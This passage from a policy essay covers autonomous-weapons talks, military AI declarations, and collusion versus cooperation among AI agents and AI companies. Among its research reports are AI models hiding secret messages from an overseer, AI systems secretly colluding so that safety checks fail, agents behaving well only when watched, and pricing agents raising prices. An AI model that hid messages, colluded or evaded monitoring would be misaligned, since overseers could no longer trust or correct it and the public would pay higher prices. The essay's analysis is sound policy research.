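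The more basic problem is that the draft applies international humanitarian law, which governs how states fight in an armed conflict. Other rules, mainly in the UN Charter, govern whether a state may use force at all. Escalation between two patrols is dangerous mostly because it could start a war, so the worst damage might occur before many of the draft's rules applied. The testing provisions are an exception, since they apply before a state uses the weapon. They call for realistic simulations, in which a state could choose to include an opponent's autonomous systems.

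The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and its chair presented it to the states preparing the convention's review conference, according to a UN transcript. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 128 states took part in the agreement. Legal scholars were less sure how much the states had agreed on, and the full title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) ends with the question "Consensus Without Agreement?" Human Rights Watch complains in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report does not reflect all the group's progress, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

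### The review conference of November 2026

By the time of the report, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties to the convention among them. Support had grown from 42 countries in September 2025, when Brazil spoke on their behalf, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

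The conference met in Geneva for five days in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with clear majority support. A dozen states wanted to finish in a year. Russia and the United States then weakened the text line by line. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. In the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, "negotiate" became "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared.

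The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty and thinks its supporters should now pursue one elsewhere. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is less partisan but describes the same outcome. It reports opposition from large arms producers and no decision on whether future measures would be binding.

The loss matters less for escalation risk than it seems to, because the proposed protocol would mostly have regulated each side's weapons separately. A vague mandate might leave room for new subjects, but adding them also requires consensus, and a state that wouldn't accept the word "negotiate" is unlikely to welcome limits on how fast its weapons may respond.

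### Resolutions, summits and declarations

Other texts cover military AI more broadly, including systems that advise commanders or warn of attacks. Some mention escalation, but none creates a binding duty.

| Text | What it contains on escalation or control | Who joined and who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action from the first REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Names the risk of unintended escalation | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
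| US-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Commits states to testing, senior oversight and the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly | Nearly 60 states, but not China or Russia |
| Blueprint from the REAIM summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Lists escalation and miscalculation among the risks, and calls for human control of nuclear decisions | 61 states, but not China |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Affirms that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi |
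| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Includes escalation, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns | 159 states in favour, with Russia and North Korea against |
| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Urges nuclear-armed states to keep human control, and raises the danger of shorter decision times | Over 100 states in favour, with the United States and Russia against |
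| Pathways to Action from the REAIM summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Covers human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and risk assessment | 35 of the 85 countries present, but not the United States or China |

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Companies, academics and campaigners attend as well as governments, so a researcher is more likely to be heard there than in most arms-control talks. But the summits have lost support among the states that matter most. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, and neither endorsed the third.

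The word "escalation" entered these texts two years before Hammond and colleagues published their report, so that report can't have been the source. Military analysts had warned about "flash wars" between autonomous systems for years. Most of the texts list escalation as one danger among several and then recommend something else, such as better testing or a clear chain of command. In terms of the five levels of recognition, they mention the risk but give advice on a related one.

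The commitments on nuclear weapons are the clearest, but they would apply only late in an escalation. In the drone example, the countries could exchange a dozen moves and sink a ship before anybody considered a nuclear weapon. A president who insisted on making the nuclear decision personally would be doing so in a crisis that machines had created. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is still valuable because it came from the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, although it has no legal force and includes no way to check compliance.

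The United States has also made and withdrawn a commitment of this kind. The first version of its political declaration, in February 2023, included human control of nuclear decisions, but the version that other states endorsed that November left it out.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

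The channel for AI incidents seems intended more for accidents with AI models than for clashes between armed forces. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The military memorandum would probably be more relevant to two patrols in a strait, but the announcement did not connect it with AI.

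After the second meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that involve AI, then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would put a person into every one of the drones' 13 replies, while the second might cover only the last few, because a close pass or a warning shot is hardly a major action. Under the second version, AI could carry out the earlier steps without a person.

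China's published account is narrower still, with nothing specific about military use. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted both countries to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

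The two presidents also want different things from these talks. Xi has called for cooperation on safety, while Trump has opposed curbs on AI, according to the headlines of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) in September and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) in November. China gives up little by calling for human control while it commits to nothing that anybody could inspect. Outsiders have almost no formal way into these talks, but they can brief officials beforehand or take part in unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts.

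### Why states refuse

Russia and the United States mainly argue that existing law is enough because the laws of war already apply to every weapon. This argument is reasonable on whether an autonomous weapon may attack a particular target. It is less convincing on escalation, because a drone could obey the laws of war in each of its 13 replies and still help to start a war.

Türkiye accepted the expert group's report on the understanding that its references to human control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. According to a UN transcript, its delegate also opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument. States building autonomous weapons have an obvious interest in this reading, but there is also a practical argument for it. A ship under attack by fast missiles may have only seconds to defend itself, so requiring a person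 to approve every shot would endanger its crew.

States also worry about being the only ones to comply. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a person approved a launch, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. This worry is a stronger argument against a ban on autonomy than against a cap on replies, since the cap in the drone example stopped the escalation even when only one side used it.

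Many treaty supporters have other priorities, which may explain why escalation gets so little attention. In its working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and for limits on the objects that other autonomous weapons may attack. Both measures would protect civilians, in keeping with the committee's humanitarian role, but neither would stop two drones that fire only at each other.

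### Measures for systems that meet

Hotlines already connect many rival governments. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, runs CATALINK, a project to build a communications system that would keep working in a crisis. A hotline is too slow to interrupt the exchange, because if officials took five minutes to reach each other, the drones would have time for 150 replies. The hotline would be useful afterwards, or during a pause, when one government could explain that nobody had ordered the first move.

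*Incident channels* could also collect less urgent cases. If two navies reported each time their uncrewed vessels reacted strangely to each other, they might notice a pattern before anybody fired. The reports would probably be brief, because each navy would have to admit faults to a rival.

*Agreed signals* could work at machine speed. The 1972 agreement between the Soviet Union and the United States to prevent incidents at sea included rules on signals and banned simulated attacks on each other's ships. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems. A drone might broadcast that it carries no crew, or that it is turning back, in a form that the other side's system recognises at once. An enemy could send a false signal to gain a few seconds, so it would be safer for a navy to let a signal delay a counter-attack than to let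 it switch off the navy's defences.

Limits on automatic replies address the cause most directly. A government could let its ships shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require an order before they attack whatever launched them. The ships could still defend themselves quickly, and each interception would end an exchange instead of adding to it. The rule would be harder to apply to drones, because intercepting a drone destroys one of the other side's aircraft.

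A government could adopt and announce some of these limits on its own, which would avoid the need for consensus and most of the argument over verification. It could also run simulations of its system facing a copy of that system. The copy would be a poor substitute for a foreign navy's drones, but if the two escalated against each other, the government would learn that its rule was dangerous without needing a rival's cooperation.

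## Asking for cooperation while warning of collusion

The ability to signal to each other would make two navies' drones safer, but it could also help two shops' pricing agents keep prices high. Campaigners therefore ask governments to support agents that communicate, trust one another and keep promises, but warn that such agents may cooperate against the public.

### Both requests in the same documents

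In one sentence of a September 2024 post, the Cooperative AI Foundation recommended training models for "pro-social cooperative behaviour" while reducing collusive, coercive and deceptive behaviour. The post gives no test for telling the two kinds of behaviour apart.

It also describes an AI negotiator that both sides could tell, in confidence, which compromises they would accept. If their positions didn't overlap, the system would securely erase everything. This could help two governments that can't risk looking weak at home. But two suppliers that wanted to fix prices could also use it to look for a price they would both accept, and a failed attempt would leave nothing for an investigator to find.

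Hammond and colleagues call for secure protocols for trusted interactions between agents and for tests of whether models collude. One of their ideas for reducing conflict is to make agents care more about future rewards, which has improved cooperation in simulations. Training agents to be patient might save a shared fishery, but patience also allows the two kettle shops to sustain a high price.

The tension also affects AI safety. Several methods for making AI safer rely on one system checking or challenging another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these may fail if the systems secretly collude. A model trained to cooperate with other systems might be bad at checking them.

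It is consistent to ask for cooperation while warning of collusion, since people also want colleagues to cooperate and competitors not to. But it is hard to write a rule that permits one and forbids the other.

### Two messages on one channel

Suppose companies A and B supply oxygen cylinders to the same hospitals, and their agents share a channel. The hospitals need 1,000 cylinders a week and buy half from each company at 40 dollars each. On Monday, A's agent reports that a compressor has failed and that A can supply only 300 cylinders this week. On Friday, the agent writes that A will charge 45 dollars from next week. Most people would want to allow Monday's message and ban Friday's.

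A rule about *content*, such as a ban on mentioning prices, would stop B from offering to fill A's missing 200 cylinders and sell them to A, because B has to quote a price. It would also allow Monday's message, which contains no price but from which B can learn that the hospitals have nowhere else to go.

The think tank ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) suggests three more careful questions about information that rivals exchange: whether it is strategic or routine, historical or timely, and combined or specific to one company. ITIF would presume an exchange lawful if the information is not strategic, is old enough and is suitably combined. Friday's message meets none of these conditions. Monday's wouldn't qualify either, because it is timely and specific to one company, as a useful warning has to be. That doesn't make it illegal, but a cautious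 lawyer might block it.

Agents can also hide content in ordinary messages. If A's agent reports a compressor pressure of 45 bar, for example, the number might actually be a price. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the trend is discouraging for anyone who hopes to catch hidden content by reading every message.

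A rule about purpose is harder to apply to software than to people. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a law paper, notes that it may be impossible to ascribe intent in the traditional sense to an AI agent. A regulator could examine the companies' instructions instead, but in the pricing experiments an ordinary instruction to maximise long-run profit was enough to raise prices.

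The *effect on third parties* seems the fairest test, but its result depends on what we compare the outcome with. Suppose B responds to Monday's message by running an extra shift to fill the missing 200 cylinders, and both companies raise their price to 50 dollars. The hospitals get all 1,000 cylinders for 50,000 dollars, which is 10,000 more than they would pay in a normal week. If A had kept quiet about its breakdown, they would have paid 32,000 dollars but been 200 cylinders short, so the message probably helped them.

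*Openness to inspection* would expose Friday's message if the agent wrote it in plain words. Letting an inspector read a channel makes collusion riskier, but letting every rival read it may make collusion easier, as the public price list did in Anthropic's experiment. Reid and colleagues add that some collusion involves no detectable communication, so any monitoring that relies on seeing an exchange will miss it.

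### Proposed answers

Some researchers define collusion by the harm it does. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) counts agents as colluding when their actions harm other agents or outsiders, whatever the agents intended, and the platform's operator decides what counts as harm. Under this definition, what the agents thought they were doing in the attack on Hugging Face would not matter. This avoids the problem of intent, but for simplicity the paper treats every action as either harmful or at least neutral for everyone. Monday's message fits neither description because it helped the hospitals in one way and hurt them in another.

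*Colosseum* (2026) proposes a way to measure collusion in a system that has a stated goal. It compares the best result the system could have achieved with the result after some agents steered it towards a goal of their own. If a company's agents could have delivered 1,000 parcels but delivered only 900 because a few of them followed a private plan, the loss is 100 parcels. The method suits a company that runs all the agents, but A, B and the hospitals have no common goal to measure against. Reid and colleagues instead define algorithmic collusion as coordination that serves the agents' own goals but breaks shared rules. That definition cannot be applied on the open internet, where nobody has agreed any rules.

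A second approach distinguishes what agents can do from what they use it for. The ability to keep promises has so many good uses that it makes more sense to test how agents use it than to remove it. Hiding a message inside ordinary text has few good uses, so developers could reasonably try to prevent it. Hammond and colleagues mention rewording each message before delivery, which would preserve the news about the compressor and might destroy a hidden code. They add that watermarks, which are hidden marks in text, have proved surprisingly hard to remove by rewording.

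Authorities could also approve the settings in which agents communicate instead of judging each message. A health regulator might open a channel for outages, with fields only for the product, the missing quantity and the expected repair date, and keep pricing agents out of it. A would still have to stop its outage agent from passing what it learned to its pricing agent, much as some firms have to keep certain teams apart. Idowu and colleagues warn that no design works everywhere, and that a design that prevents price collusion in a marketplace could be counterproductive among robots meant to work together.

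The two aims clash most directly over identity. The foundation wants identifiers for agents, partly because agents that recognise each other can build trust. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form the stable partnerships that collusion requires. In the futures market's compromise, only the regulator sees the names. That would suit the oxygen suppliers' prices but not the outage channel, where B needs to know who has broken down.

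Open protocols with logs would give investigators evidence. Idowu and colleagues want platforms to record agents' messages, their actions (such as bids and prices) and any changes to shared memory. Auditors could then replay an episode with some of the communication removed. If the two suppliers' prices still rose together, the messages probably weren't the cause, and the auditors could check whether both companies' costs had gone up. Random audits would make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

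Existing anti-cartel tools need more adaptation. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that adapts leniency to pricing agents. Suppose agents A and B both charge $45, and A doesn't cut its price because it expects B to retaliate. The platform promises to top up the income of whichever agent cuts its price first, but only if others then punish it by cutting theirs. Retaliation would then no longer deter A, B would have less reason to retaliate, and in theory the price would fall without the platform paying anything. However, agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, or file false reports against honest competitors.

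Certificates might be easier to introduce. In some public tenders, companies have to state that they have not consulted their competitors about their bids, which makes it easier to prosecute those that lie. A's managers could certify that A's agents do not exchange future prices with competitors' agents. People would then be responsible, and no court would have to decide what a program intended. But an honest manager might still sign without knowing what the agents had learned to do.

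### The boundary problem

Idowu and colleagues call the unresolved difficulty the "boundary problem", which includes two questions. The first is whether the agents coordinated at all. Agents with similar training or the same market data may act alike, and so look like a cartel, without influencing one another. Better logs and replays should gradually make this easier to answer.

The other question is whether the coordination was harmful, and better logs can't settle it. Idowu and colleagues want a baseline of normal competition for each field, but concede that nobody may have one for new uses of AI. They also blame detection algorithms for struggling with the nuance required, which understates the problem. Even with a perfect record of the oxygen suppliers' week, somebody would have to decide whether 200 extra cylinders were worth the higher price, and a regulator or legislature has a better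 claim to make that choice than the designer of a detection program.

Mistakes are costly in both directions. Lax monitoring misses collusion, while harsh penalties may make agents so cautious that they avoid useful cooperation.

### When fear of collusion stops useful communication

An official who has heard only about cartels might ban competitors' agents from communicating. An experiment by Hammond and colleagues suggests the harm this could do. They trained one model on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling to the left. The models then failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. The experiment did not test a ban, and it used old models, but even a very capable driver can't always guess which side another driver will choose.

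A ban might also achieve less than the official wants, because pricing agents can collude without exchanging messages. The hospitals could therefore lose the outage reports and still pay more for their oxygen. A better rule would ban messages between pricing agents and leave the outage channel open.

According to Just Security, American law is already so unclear that AI companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. This may be a bigger obstacle for start-ups, which have less money for legal reviews. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, cites a Lawfare article suggesting that competition law may have discouraged them from including unreleased models. The same worry could affect the joint tests of agents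 that Hammond and colleagues want, because developers would have to share products still in development.

Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests. Both views could be right, since a company's lawyers can still block a lawful project.

### Safety agreements between AI companies

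Cooperation between AI companies, like cooperation between AI agents, raises the question of when it harms outsiders. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned that collaboration between AI laboratories could raise competition-law issues even when its purpose was beneficial. It cites a US Supreme Court case in which a professional society argued that price competition between engineers was unsafe. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of competition law.

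A joint pause in AI development is legally riskier than a shared warning because agreements between rivals to produce less can violate competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities and resume once safety thresholds are met. Companies that pause independently, perhaps under public pressure, raise little legal concern, but an agreement to pause attracts more scrutiny. Courts likewise distinguish between prices that companies set independently and prices they agree on.

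Companies have been moving closer to that line. Lawfare quotes an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one.

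Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a California federal court. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Asking for permission may therefore have made the companies' position worse.

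Officials and commentators also suspected the companies' motives. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the rules would keep newcomers out, though he said this was his personal opinion. The Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. These are accusations, and a company can sincerely fear a technology while profiting from limits on its rivals. Accounts of the request also differ, since Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver, whereas Law360 reports that companies approached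 Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects competition specialists' views on whether companies need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, such as letters in which the Justice Department responds to a company's plan in advance. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, which would also mean companies didn't need to agree among themselves.

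In February 2026, the antitrust agencies had already asked for comments on their guidance about collaboration. In response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear legal protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In July, Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of advanced models.

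A company that tells a rival about a flaw that lets attackers bypass a model's safeguards is sharing a warning, while telling a rival when it will release its next model is closer to collusion. Protecting the exchange of warnings seems justified, and lawmakers could do that without deciding whether companies may agree on the pace of development. If a slowdown is necessary, a government order would be easier to defend than a private deal because the companies would not be choosing how much to compete.

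### When to mention only one risk

Campaigners need to consider whether a measure that helps AI agents cooperate could also help them collude, or whether a measure against collusion could hinder cooperation. They don't need to explain the whole tension to every official.

| Request | Risks to mention | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation of pricing agents | Collusion | A competition authority can't fix booking loops, and praise of cooperation may help the sellers' lawyers |
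| Signals between two navies' drones | Conflict | The navies need the drones to communicate, and a cartel is not the danger |
| A test of one company's own team of agents | Whichever the company is likely to face | The test neither opens nor closes a channel between competitors |
| A shared channel or identifiers for competitors' agents | Miscoordination and collusion | The design that prevents one may help the other |
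| A ban on messages between competitors' agents | Collusion and miscoordination | The ban may also block warnings |

Mentioning one risk is usually clearer, and officials are more likely to act on a problem within their powers. The 2024 post accurately pairs "pro-social" and "collusive" behaviour, but this gives an official little to act on. It would be more useful to say which agents should exchange what information, and who may read it.

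The word "cooperation" has also needed more care since the dispute over the slowdown. If campaigners ask governments to support cooperation between AI companies, officials may think they are asking for an antitrust exemption. A request for six companies to run their agents together in a government laboratory, without discussing prices or release dates, is much harder to misunderstand.
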